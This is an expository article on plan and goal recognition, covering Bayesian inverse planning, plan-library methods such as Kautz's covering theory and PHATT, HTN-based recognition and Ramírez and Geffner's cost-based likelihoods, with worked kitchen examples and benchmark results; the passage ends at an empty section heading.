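# Plan recognition and Bayesian inverse planning: inferring people's goals from their actions

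## What it takes to infer a goal from actions

Plan recognition is the task of inferring a person's goal, and their plan for reaching it, from their actions. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have worked on it since the 1970s, with intended uses including dialogue systems, software help, smart homes, and robots that share a workspace with people. Bayesian inverse planning is one approach. The observer models how a roughly rational person would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to find which goals best explain the actions.

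A woman walks across her kitchen, picks up the kettle and fills it at the tap. Her husband, reading at the table, concludes that she is making tea. She is the *actor* and he is the *observer*. The *state* is everything relevant about the kitchen at a given moment, such as where she is standing and whether the kettle is full. An *action* turns one state into another and has a *cost*, in time or effort. Her *goal* is the condition she is trying to bring about, which is having a cup of tea. Her *plan* is the sequence of actions that leads there, which is to fill the kettle, boil it, find a mug and pour. If chance can affect what her actions do, the plan has to be a rule that gives an action for every state she might end up in.

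The husband sees neither the goal nor the plan, and filling a kettle fits many goals besides tea. He can narrow them down by assuming that people choose reasonably efficient ways to get what they want. If she had wanted a glass of cold water, she could have held a glass under the tap. Going to the kettle is therefore evidence against that goal, even though she could have poured cold water from the kettle.

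### The problem stated formally

Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021), define a goal recognition task by a model of the domain, a starting state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. An ordinary planning task has the same model and starting state but only one goal, and its solution is a plan. In goal recognition, the observer sees some or all of the plan's actions and must infer the goal. The Bayesian version also requires a prior probability for each candidate goal.

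The domain model describes what actions do. In classical planning, its simplest form, a state is a list of facts and an action has preconditions, effects and a cost. "Fill the kettle" requires that the woman is at the sink with the kettle in her hand. It adds the fact that the kettle is full, deletes the fact that it is empty, and costs, say, one unit. Each action has one outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives a probability for each state that might follow. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a Markov decision process for figures moving through simple mazes, although the figures' moves always succeeded. Until a figure reached its goal, a straight step cost 1, a diagonal step √2 and standing still 1, so a perfectly rational figure would take the shortest path.

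Observations are often incomplete. The survey treats them as the output of the observer's sensors, so an action can produce zero or more observations. If the husband looks down at his newspaper while his wife fills the kettle, that action produces none. If he sees the kettle but mistakes it for a saucepan, his observation is noisy. An observer may also detect states rather than actions. For example, a camera may identify a full kettle on its base more reliably than the movement of filling it.

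The simplest output is a list of the goals consistent with the observations. This list can be empty when the observations are noisy, and it can still include every candidate goal when there are few observations. A ranking of the goals avoids both problems. A posterior, which is the probability of each goal given the observations, also shows how much more probable one goal is than another.

### Bayes' rule for goals

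Write g for a goal and o for the observations. With the environment held fixed, the rule is

P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / Σ P(o | g′) × P(g′)

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. It reflects what people in this environment usually want, and it also settles which goals are possible at all. P(o | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with goal g would produce these observations. In inverse planning it comes from running a planner forwards: the observer works out what someone with goal g would do, allows for some departure from the best plan, and reads off how probable the observed actions are. The denominator makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

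Suppose the husband considers three goals: making tea, filling a hot-water bottle and watering a houseplant. Tea is the most common goal in this house, so he gives it a prior of 0.7. If she wants tea or a hot-water bottle, there is a 60 percent chance that she will fill the kettle (on other days it is already full). If she wants to water the plant, the chance is only 10 percent, because there is a watering can by the sink.

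| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Hot-water bottle | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Houseplant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

After seeing her use the kettle, the husband can nearly rule out the plant, but the odds of tea against the hot-water bottle are still seven to one in favor of tea. To distinguish those two goals better, he needs to see an action that is more probable under one than under the other. Suppose the probability that she next opens the cupboard where the mugs are is 0.5 if her goal is tea and 0.05 for each of the other goals. If she opens it, the posterior probability of tea rises to about 0.98.

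The prior matters, but according to *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, most goal recognition methods ignore it and give every goal the same starting probability. With equal priors, the husband would have given tea and the hot-water bottle a probability of 46 percent each after the kettle. The survey adds that uniform priors may make a recogniser easier to deceive, because it then relies only on the actions, which an actor can choose to mislead it.

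The observer can also use the posterior to predict a future action, by weighting the action's probability under each goal by that goal's posterior probability and adding up the results. Suppose the woman is 95 percent likely to switch the kettle on if she wants tea or a hot-water bottle, and 5 percent likely if she wants to water the plant. After the kettle is full, the husband should expect her to switch it on with a probability of about 0.91, which is higher than the 0.84 he gives to tea. An observer can be surer of the next step than of the goal behind it, which is useful if he only wants to help with that step.

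### Activities, goals and plans

Researchers have used the name "plan recognition" for at least three different problems. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) distinguishes them by their inputs and outputs. Activity recognition takes noisy sensor readings over time and labels each stretch of them, as when a program labels video of a kitchen "walking" and then "filling kettle". The main difficulty is the noise. Goal recognition takes discrete symbols, such as those labels, and returns a goal, perhaps with a probability. It is difficult because one piece of evidence supports several conflicting hypotheses. Plan recognition takes the same symbols but returns a structure that relates actions to goals and remaining steps, such as that someone has filled the kettle in order to boil water and still has to boil it and find a mug.

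Whether an application needs the plan or only the goal depends on what the user must know. Someone defending a computer network needs the plan, because they want to know how far an intruder has got as well as what the intruder is after. The goal alone may be enough where speed matters more than detail, as the 2021 review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* points out. Whether something counts as an action or a goal also depends on the level of description. In the review's example, going to the bakery is an action towards the goal of getting bread, but it is also a goal, and leaving the house is an action towards it. According to the tutorial, a well-known 2009 paper called "Plan recognition as planning" was really about goal recognition. Geib advises against the term "intent recognition" because philosophers, soldiers and the general public each mean something different by it.

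### One episode or a lasting preference

Inverse planning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function that assigns each state or action a number for how much the actor values it. Baker and colleagues mention the two together, and the mathematics overlaps. A goal is in effect a very simple reward function that penalizes every step until a certain condition holds. Goal recognition picks from a short list of such functions, while inverse reinforcement learning usually searches a much larger space.

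The more useful distinction is between goals, which belong to one episode, and preferences, which last across many. The woman's goal of having tea ends when she has drunk it. Her preference for tea over coffee, and for waiting for the kettle over using the microwave, carries over to other mornings and other kitchens. Baker and colleagues also distinguish general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which arise afresh in each. Estimating preferences normally takes behaviour from many episodes, and some further principle for choosing among the answers, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Each inference can inform the other. For example, the husband can use what he has seen over a month of mornings to set his prior probability that she wants tea.

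### Where the idea came from

Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson named the problem in *The plan recognition problem* (1978). They asked for a program that takes a sequence of actions, infers the actor's goal and organises the actions into a structure showing which serve which. Their system, BELIEVER, was a psychological theory of how human observers do this. Schmidt's earlier paper on the project, *Understanding Human Action*, explained why an observer cannot infer purpose from consequences alone. One action may make another possible without the actor having done it for that reason. If a woman opens a window and later hears the postman through it, she did not necessarily open it to listen for him. Saying that she did attributes a belief to her, and the observer needs reasons for that. Someone handing over a quarter may be buying, repaying or helping, depending on their beliefs and motives.

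The BELIEVER group also ran experiments in which people read a series of actions and stopped at intervals to summarise what the actor was trying to do (described in Blaylock, 2001, *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*). People gave one hypothesis, even when the evidence was ambiguous. They kept it vague if they lacked detail ("John is getting something to eat") and replaced it when later actions contradicted it. Most recognition programs since then have instead kept many hypotheses and narrowed them down. Asking for a summary tends to invite a single answer, so people's single hypotheses may not count against a Bayesian account of human judgment. When Baker and colleagues asked people to rate every marked goal, the ratings were spread out early in a path and became more concentrated as it went on.

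The assumption of rationality has a separate source in philosophy. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. By default, the predictor assumes the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation. The predictor also starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate, though Dennett set aside the hard cases of irrationality. Inverse planning reverses this strategy by inferring beliefs and desires from actions.

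György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants can interpret actions without attributing beliefs or desires. In the *teleological stance*, as they define it in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), infants relate an action, a goal state and the physical constraints of the situation by assuming that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. The first evidence came from Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle made its old jump than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected.

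That result allows simpler explanations, for instance that infants just expect things to move straight when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this by making both paths curved. Twenty infants aged six months first saw a ball jump over tall barriers, with each jump matched to the barrier's height. When the barrier was then made much lower, they looked for an average of 16.2 seconds at a needlessly high jump and 11.4 seconds at a low one, though the high jump was the familiar one. The high jump was also faster, so a second experiment put the barrier beyond the goal to check whether infants simply like high, fast movement. From three experiments with 60 infants in total, Liu and Spelke concluded that infants expect agents to act efficiently, even agents that have acted inefficiently before. This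 supports the view that people assume efficiency from very early in life. The displays had only one goal object, so the results are not evidence that infants weigh up rival goals.

Baker and colleagues turned the teleological scheme into a model in which actions depend only on the environment and the actor's goal. It is the special case of Dennett's picture in which the actor sees the whole environment, so the observer doesn't have to infer the actor's beliefs.

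### Choices in building a recogniser

A recogniser can get its likelihood from a plan library, which stores the known ways to achieve each goal. It can also use a large record of past behaviour to estimate how often people with each goal take each action. A planner needs neither and can handle a kitchen that nobody has described before, but it needs a correct model of what actions do and has to solve a planning problem for each candidate goal.

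Anyone building a plan recognition system must decide what mistakes the actor can make. The most common assumption is that she acts optimally or close to it. This is partly for practical reasons, because if plans can include pointless steps, infinitely many plans reach any goal, and a method that filters goals by generating plans cannot generate them all. Real people get distracted, fail to think ahead and hold false beliefs. A woman who fills the kettle without knowing the power is off will not get tea, but tea is still her goal. *A Model Of Plan Inference*, an abstract on inferring plans in conversation, criticizes earlier models for giving actor and observer identical beliefs about actions, which left them unable to produce suitable replies to questions that arose from a plan that would not work. The builder must also decide whether to assume the actor is indifferent to being watched,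 trying to be understood or trying to mislead.

The list of candidate goals deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Posterior probabilities add up to one over the listed goals even if the true goal is missing. If the woman is descaling the kettle, and the vinegar is in the same cupboard as the mugs, the husband would still calculate a 98 percent probability that she is making tea. The list also affects how many mistakes the observer has to assume. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. An observer who allows only a single fixed destination has to call her erratic, but one who allows for changing goals or errands on the way can suppose that she changed her mind or had just posted a letter.

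How the inferred goal will be used affects what the inference must provide. Mirsky and colleagues use an example, adapted from work on human-robot teams, in which a robot helps Alice make breakfast. She will have either coffee, which requires grinding beans, or juice, which requires pressing oranges. If grinding the beans saves her two minutes when she wants coffee and wastes three when she doesn't, the robot should start grinding only once the probability of coffee exceeds 60 percent. The robot therefore needs a probability, not just a ranking of the two goals, and it needs that probability early enough to act on it.

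## Matching actions to a library of known plans

A recogniser that uses a plan library looks for the entries that contain the actions it has observed, and does no planning of its own. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller 2013, first published in 1999) gives a typical library for the operator of an imaginary space station. She can increase the available power either by starting a generator or by reducing consumption. To reduce consumption, she opens an access panel and then shuts off two experiments in either order. The library is a tree in which each goal branches into alternative methods, and each method branches into steps that must all be carried out. A step can be a single action or a subtask with methods of its own. Ordering constraints specify which steps must come before others.

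A library for the woman in the kitchen might have three goals and one subtask.

| Goal or subtask | Steps | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | Boil water, take a mug, pour water over a tea bag | Pouring comes last |
| Fill a hot-water bottle | Boil water, fetch the bottle, pour water into it | Pouring comes last |
| Warm some milk | Take a mug, pour in milk, microwave it | As listed |
| Boil water (subtask) | Fill the kettle, switch it on | As listed |

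Making tea and filling a hot-water bottle both involve boiling water, and making tea and warming milk both use a mug. The library can also record that making tea and warming milk are both kinds of "make a hot drink", so the observer can recognise that someone is making a hot drink before working out which one.

### The fewest plans that cover the actions

Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general theory of reasoning with such libraries in 1986, and Kautz set it out in full in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). Recognizing plans from a library is difficult because the library supports inference from plans to actions, not from actions to plans. It implies that anyone who makes tea fills the kettle, but not that anyone who fills the kettle is making tea.

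Kautz closed the gap by assuming that the library is complete. Every step that occurs must belong to some listed plan. The listed kinds of a thing are its only kinds, so if the library lists only tea and warm milk as hot drinks, a hot drink that isn't tea must be warm milk. Nothing belongs to two kinds at once unless the library provides for it. These assumptions treat each observation separately. To combine observations, Kautz also assumed that the actor is pursuing the fewest top-level plans that account for everything observed, where a top-level plan is one that is not a step in a larger plan.

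Suppose the woman fills the kettle. That step occurs only in boiling water, which occurs only in making tea and filling a hot-water bottle, so she must be doing one of those. Then she takes a mug, which is a step in making tea or warming milk. The program concludes that she is making tea, because that one plan explains both actions, whereas filling a bottle and warming milk would be two plans.

If she now fetches the hot-water bottle, no single goal covers all three actions. The program then allows two goals and finds two smallest covers: filling the bottle and making tea, or filling the bottle and making warm milk. It withdraws its conclusion about tea and keeps what the two covers share, which is that she is filling a bottle, making a hot drink, and going to switch the kettle on.

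Kautz's example shows the weakness of preferring the explanation with the fewest plans. A man gets a gun and goes to a bank. The library lists hiking, hunting, cashing a cheque and robbing a bank. Robbery alone explains both actions, so the program concludes that he is robbing the bank, although he could be cashing a cheque on his way to go hunting. The program reaches the second explanation only if someone tells it that he isn't a robber. Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic method has the advantage here because it can account for some plans being more common than others.

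### Adding probabilities

In the kettle and mug example, suppose that the three goals arise independently, each with a probability of 0.1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the observer is certain to see both steps if the person's goals require them. The probability that she wants only tea is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The probability that she wants the bottle and the milk but not tea is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The single plan is therefore nine times as probable as the pair, without any rule in favour of fewer plans.

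Now suppose it is winter, and the probabilities are 0.5 for the bottle, 0.5 for the milk and 0.2 for tea. Tea alone, the smallest cover, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bottle with milk has 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the pair is now four times as probable.

Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman did this kind of calculation with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain statements and whose arrows are direct influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, a 1989 paper (Charniak and Goldman, 2013), explains how to build such a network from a plan library. Each observed action or object gets a node, and so does each plan that has a place for it. A third kind of node represents the claim that the action or object fills that place in the plan. The observer needs this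 third kind because a kettle can be full for reasons that have nothing to do with tea. Kautz had met the same problem in logic, where even someone who sees every step of a plan cannot deduce the plan without assuming that the steps belong together.

Charniak and Goldman's main example is a story in which a man has killed himself and there was a rope in the closet. Let E be the prior probability that any two things mentioned are the same thing, here the rope in the closet and whatever the plan used. Let R be the prior probability that any given object is a rope. Seeing the rope multiplies the probability that the plan used a rope by about 1 + E/R, so the probability doubles if E equals R and barely changes if E is much smaller than R. Charniak and Goldman used this to explain why readers of stories jump to conclusions they would resist in real life. Authors mention objects because the objects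 matter, which raises E.

Computing exact probabilities in these networks is intractable in general, and Charniak and Goldman's program was too slow to be practical. A later program, Wimp3, built its network word by word as it read, and expanded only the hypotheses that were probable enough (*Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks*, 2013). To find candidate plans, it spread markers outwards through the library from each observation, and a plan became a candidate where two trails of markers met. Most trails were useless. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition*, a paper from 1991, Carroll and Charniak (2013) cut these off early by calculating an upper limit on each trail's probability, and report raising the proportion of good trails above 90 percent.

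The prior probabilities are harder to obtain. Charniak and Goldman wrote that they wanted to collect statistics but had no idea how. Carroll and Charniak intended to estimate theirs by counting how often each plan appears in the explanations of a large collection of stories.

### Parsing actions as they arrive

According to Goldman and colleagues, neither the covering theory nor these networks could represent the fact that an action has not happened *yet*. To fix this, they modeled how a person carries out plans. The actor first chooses a set of goals and a method for each. At any moment, her *pending set* contains every action whose required predecessors are complete. She picks one of these actions, and in the simplest version each is equally likely. That action leaves the set, and any action it makes possible joins.

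Suppose the kettle is on, and the woman wants either tea alone or tea and a hot-water bottle. If she wants tea alone, the only pending action is to take a mug, so she takes one with probability 1. If she wants both, fetching the bottle is also pending, so she takes the mug with probability 1/2. Seeing her take the mug instead of fetching the bottle therefore halves the observer's odds that she wants both.

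On the space station, opening one panel and starting a generator are the first two steps in raising the oxygen level and the only two steps in one way of increasing power. After both actions, each goal has a probability of 0.64. When the operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat but still hasn't started the oxygen generator, the probability of the power goal rises to 0.83 and that of the oxygen goal falls to 0.31. The model also distinguishes the operator's actions from the program's. If she performs a step that belongs to only one plan, she must be following that plan, but if the program performs the step for her, the probabilities of her goals don't change.

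Christopher Geib and Goldman developed this approach into an algorithm called PHATT, which they described in full in 2009. It treats recognition rather like parsing, with goals as sentences, subtasks as phrases and actions as words. An ordinary parser would do badly because people work on several goals at once and do many steps in any order, and a grammar that spells out every permitted order becomes enormous. PHATT instead keeps a set of partly built plan trees. Each new action either extends an existing tree at a point where a step is due or starts a new tree. The program keeps every combination as a separate explanation with its own pending set. An explanation's weight is the product of the probabilities of its goals, its methods and the choices of action. A goal's probability is the summed weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations.

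The number of explanations grows quickly. After the kettle there are two, tea and the bottle. After the mug there are four, even if she can have each goal only once:

- she is making tea, and both actions belong to it
- the kettle is for tea and the mug is for milk
- the kettle is for the bottle and the mug is for tea
- the kettle is for the bottle and the mug is for milk

If ten actions in a row had two independent readings each, there would be 1,024 ways to interpret the sequence. *SLIM* (Reuth Mirsky and Kobi Gal, 2017) describes the algorithm PHATT as building all possible plans with each new observation, and several later algorithms try to reduce this work. Geib, Maraist and Goldman designed one of them, Yappr, to rewrite strings of symbols instead of building trees (*A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, 2008).

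### Hierarchical task networks

Plan libraries usually leave out most of the effects that steps have on the world. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) keeps the goals, methods and ordering constraints, and gives each action preconditions and effects. A planner can then break a goal down into actions while checking that each action is possible at that point in the plan. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) uses such a planner to recognise goals. It rewrites the planning problem so that any valid plan must contain the observed actions in order, and the planner selects one of the candidate goals as the answer. This method gives no probabilities, and it tends to select the goal whose matching plan takes the least effort to carry out.

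*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) adds a likelihood. PHATT was already hierarchical and probabilistic, but the new framework does this with an HTN planner. It assumes that behaviour arises in three stages. The actor first breaks her goal down, favouring less demanding methods. She then orders the steps by picking at random among those that are ready, much as in the pending set. Finally, the observer sees some or all of the actions she has completed so far, without knowing how far through the plan she is. If every stopping point is equally likely, each has a probability of 1/5 in a four-step plan and 1/10 in a nine-step plan, so the shorter plan gets a higher likelihood when both fit the observed actions equally well.

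Adding up every possible plan would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues use two plans for each goal, one that includes the observed actions and one that is free to ignore them. The likelihood depends on how much worse the first is than the second. Suppose making soup normally takes 4 steps, but 6 if the plan has to include the observed actions, while making stew takes 7 steps and includes them anyway. The 2018 method would choose soup, because 6 is less than 7. In the simpler of the two versions Zhang and colleagues tested, soup has a likelihood of e⁻², or about 0.14, and stew has a likelihood of 1. With equal priors, the posterior probability of stew is 88 percent.

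They tested the framework on a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. To save time, the program considered at most five candidates per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method found the true goal when given every action up to that point.

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
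| 2018 method, single answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Three-stage model, top answer | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Three-stage model, top three answers | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |

The first two rows are directly comparable. The new model is better early on and worse from 60 percent onwards. The top-three figures are much higher, but giving three possible answers is easier than giving one. When the researchers removed a fifth of the actions at random, the new model's top answer lost most of its early advantage, scoring 4.9 percent against 4.0 at the first point and 21.8 against 22.0 at the second. The new model was also slower in the fully observed tests, averaging 23.9 seconds per problem compared with 5.1.

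Zhang and colleagues attribute the later losses to the test data, which came from planners that minimise cost, whereas their model assumes a less careful actor. This is plausible, since their simpler cost-based version nearly matched the 2018 method's single answers late in the plan. Testing on planners' output also means the results don't show which model would better recognise people's goals. In Monroe, a standard test domain with ten types of goal, the new method had the true goal in its top three 65 percent of the time after seeing a tenth of the plan, compared with 30 percent for the older method. Both reached 100 percent after three tenths. The researchers left out problems that took the older method more than 500 seconds.

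### When a library is worth writing

Libraries suit work that follows stable procedures. Goldman and colleagues had in mind operators handling emergencies in industrial plants, where procedures are already written down and an assistant needs to know which step comes next. Kautz limited his theory to stereotyped behaviour, for which a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal.

Writing the library is a lot of work. Kautz's entry for making a pasta dish has only three steps, but it also has to specify that the cook boils the same noodles she makes, that she boils them after making them, that she is in the kitchen and that she is dexterous. He describes this entry as incomplete. Adding a plan can also invalidate existing assumptions. For example, someone who adds meat ravioli has to give up the assumption that no pasta dish is a meat dish.

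A plan that nobody listed, such as descaling the kettle, causes worse problems, because the program can explain actions only with the plans in its library. Zhang and colleagues showed that the 2018 method is fragile by adding one stray action to a trace of someone making spaghetti carbonara. When the cook added milk to a second pan, the program inferred that she was also making vanilla pudding. When she added spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. Their own framework can in theory treat such actions as irrelevant and keep the true goal as a candidate, but they could not test this because they had no planner that could insert extra actions into a plan.

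Goldman and colleagues' partial remedy is to let a listed action occur for its own sake. For example, an operator may check the temperature out of habit, with no intention of changing it. This doesn't help when someone combines actions towards a goal in a new way. Kautz considered letting the program construct new plans from the actions' preconditions and effects, but decided against it because there are infinitely many possible plans and he did not yet have a way to control the search.

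## Comparing plan costs with an off-the-shelf planner

Two decades after Kautz, planners could handle the searches he had avoided, and Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used them to do without a plan library. The planner works out plans for each candidate goal from a description of the actions. Someone still has to list the goals, such as descaling a kettle, but doesn't have to write down how people achieve them.

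Combined goals are also easier to handle. If the woman wants both tea and a hot-water bottle, the planner searches for one plan that achieves both, which may require boiling the kettle only once.

### Keeping the goals that fit

A perfectly rational actor follows an *optimal plan*, one with the lowest possible cost. Ramírez and Geffner kept a goal if at least one of its optimal plans contained the observed actions in order, with any number of unobserved actions in between. To check this, the program finds the lowest cost of reaching the goal, then the lowest cost with a plan that includes the observations. If the two costs are equal, the program keeps the goal.

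In one example, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. The shortest plan that includes the observed moves still takes 14 for "tray" but more for the other two, so only "tray" remains a candidate.

Finding optimal plans is slow. In a navigation test with about 11 possible destinations, the exact method took more than half an hour per problem. Ramírez and Geffner also tried a rough estimate that involved no search and took about half a second. Given 30 percent of the actor's moves, the estimate kept the same destinations as the exact method.

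The more serious problem is that the test doesn't allow for mistakes. Suppose the woman crosses the kitchen to look out of the window before she fills the kettle. The trip isn't part of any optimal plan for making tea, filling a hot-water bottle or watering the plant. It raises the cost of all three goals, so the program eliminates all three, whether the trip adds one step or ten.

### Turning extra cost into a probability

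Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) replaced this test with a probability based on the size of the extra cost. For each goal, the method compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. An ordinary planner can find both plans once the program adds some facts to the description of the actions.

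Suppose the husband sees his wife fill the kettle and then take a mug. In the new description, filling the kettle also makes a fact called "seen-1" true. Taking a mug makes "seen-2" true, but only if "seen-1" is already true. A plan therefore makes "seen-2" true only if it contains both actions in that order. The program calls the planner twice for each candidate goal, once with the added goal condition that "seen-2" is true and once with the added condition that it is false. A plan that meets the second condition can still include one of the two actions, or both in the opposite order.

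Let Δ be the cost of the cheapest plan that complies with the observations minus the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood is

P(o | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer assumes the actor favours cheaper plans. To get this formula, Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of complying with the observations is proportional to exp(−β × cost of complying), and that the probability of not complying is proportional to exp(−β × cost of not complying). The actor must do one or the other, so the two probabilities add up to one.

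The likelihood is 0.5 when Δ is zero. It is lower when Δ is positive, which means the observed actions are a detour, and higher when Δ is negative, which means avoiding them would be a detour. It reaches 1 when no plan for the goal can avoid the observed actions.

Ramírez and Geffner's main example is an actor wandering across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals, labelled A to F. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The path isn't a shortest path to any of the goals, so the 2009 test eliminates all six. After the sixth step, the minimum cost of reaching A is 7 + 3√2 (about 11.24) by a route that includes the moves so far and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.07) by one that doesn't, so Δ is about 3.17. For C, Δ is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. Both are below 0.5 because the path is a detour on the way to either goal, but the detour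 is much smaller for C.

The choice of β has a large effect. The last column of this table gives the posterior probability of C if A and C were the only candidates and had equal priors.

| β | Likelihood for A | Likelihood for C | Posterior of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 99% |

The actor was heading for E. With all six goals included, C and D were the most probable after step 7, and E alone was the most probable after step 11.

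Ramírez and Geffner compare against the lowest-cost plan that does *not* comply, even though the lowest-cost plan of any kind would be easier to find, because some goals predict the observations better than others. Suppose an actor who can't move diagonally begins by walking straight up. Goal M is ten squares straight ahead, while L and R are just as far up but five squares to either side. Walking straight up adds nothing to the cost of reaching any of these goals. Avoiding it would add two steps for M and none for L or R, so Δ is −2 for M and 0 for the others. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posterior probability is about 47 percent for M and about 27 percent each for L and R. M is more likely because anyone taking a shortest path there has to walk straight up, whereas someone going to L or R could turn off at any point.

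### Counting only the cheapest plan

The formula approximates the probability of the observations given a goal. The exact value is the total probability of all the plans for that goal that include the observations, but Ramírez and Geffner use only the lowest-cost plan that includes them and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost and only one includes the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, although an actor choosing at random among the four would produce the observations a quarter of the time.

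*Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives a more extreme example. An obstacle leaves only two shortest paths to goal L, while goal R has 3,003. Suppose the actor walks five squares straight up, as one of the two paths to L does. The formula gives both goals a likelihood of 0.5, because each has some shortest paths that begin this way and some that don't. But an actor choosing at random among the shortest paths would begin this way half the time when going to L, and only about 8 percent of the time when going to R (252 of the 3,003 paths). With equal priors, the posterior probability of L should be about 86 percent, but the formula gives 50 percent.

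The approximation introduces little error if lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones, and if the best plans on the two sides are unique or differ in cost. An alternative is to count more plans. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) sample plans for a goal, weight each one, and define the likelihood as the share of the total weight held by plans that begin with the observed actions. If one of four equally weighted plans begins that way, the likelihood is 1/4. They use this likelihood to guide a planner's search, not to recognise anyone's goal, and its value depends on which plans are sampled.

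The 2010 method also requires every action to have a fixed outcome, and the actor and observer must both know the starting state, but it tolerates gaps in the observations. Baker and colleagues' model, which computes a probability for each action in turn, needs an unbroken record of the actions so far and a stored value for every action in every state.

### Accuracy, ties and running time

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six sets of problems. They translated three of the sets by hand from published plan libraries, and the other three were variants of standard planning problems. The observer saw between 10 and 100 percent of the actions in a hidden plan, and every goal had the same prior. *Accuracy* here is the percentage of problems in which the true goal had the highest probability, including ties. *Spread* is the average number of goals with the highest probability.

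The table compares an optimal planner with a fast one that stops at the first plan it finds, when the observer sees 10 percent of the actions. Each cell gives accuracy, spread and average time per problem.

| Problem set | Candidate goals | Optimal planner | Fast planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words (spelling with blocks) | 20 | 100%, 6.0, 1,184 s | 0%, 1.7, 53 s |
| Intrusion (attacks on servers) | 15 | 100%, 1.8, 26 s | 100%, 2.2, 3.7 s |
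| Logistics (delivering packages) | 10 | 90%, 2.3, 121 s | 60%, 1.8, 4.4 s |
| Grid (moving keys between cells) | 7.5 on average | 75%, 1.4, 73 s | 75%, 1.4, 4.0 s |
| Kitchen (preparing a meal) | 3 | 88%, 1.3, 78 s | 88%, 1.3, 1.6 s |
| Campus (a student's activity) | 2 | 93%, 1.3, 0.7 s | 67%, 1.3, 0.7 s |

With the optimal planner, accuracy was 100 percent in all six sets once the observer saw half the actions, and the spread never exceeded 2.3. The fast planner did nearly as well in most sets, but in Block Words its accuracy was 73 percent even with the whole plan visible. A third option, letting the planner keep improving its plans for up to 240 seconds, matched the optimal planner's accuracy everywhere except in Block Words with 10 percent of the actions visible.

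If the few visible actions are necessary for a wrong goal but optional for the true one, a good observer should favour the wrong goal, so perfect accuracy isn't always the right target.

High accuracy also means little if the spread is large. In 2015, E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, reran these comparisons on new problems. One rough way of estimating costs was 100 percent accurate in Block Words but had a spread of 20.26, because it ranked practically every candidate joint first.

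The main drawback is time. A Block Words problem with 20 goals requires 40 plans, which took the optimal planner between 20 and 35 minutes. An observer following someone live has to replan after every new observation.

### Doing less planning

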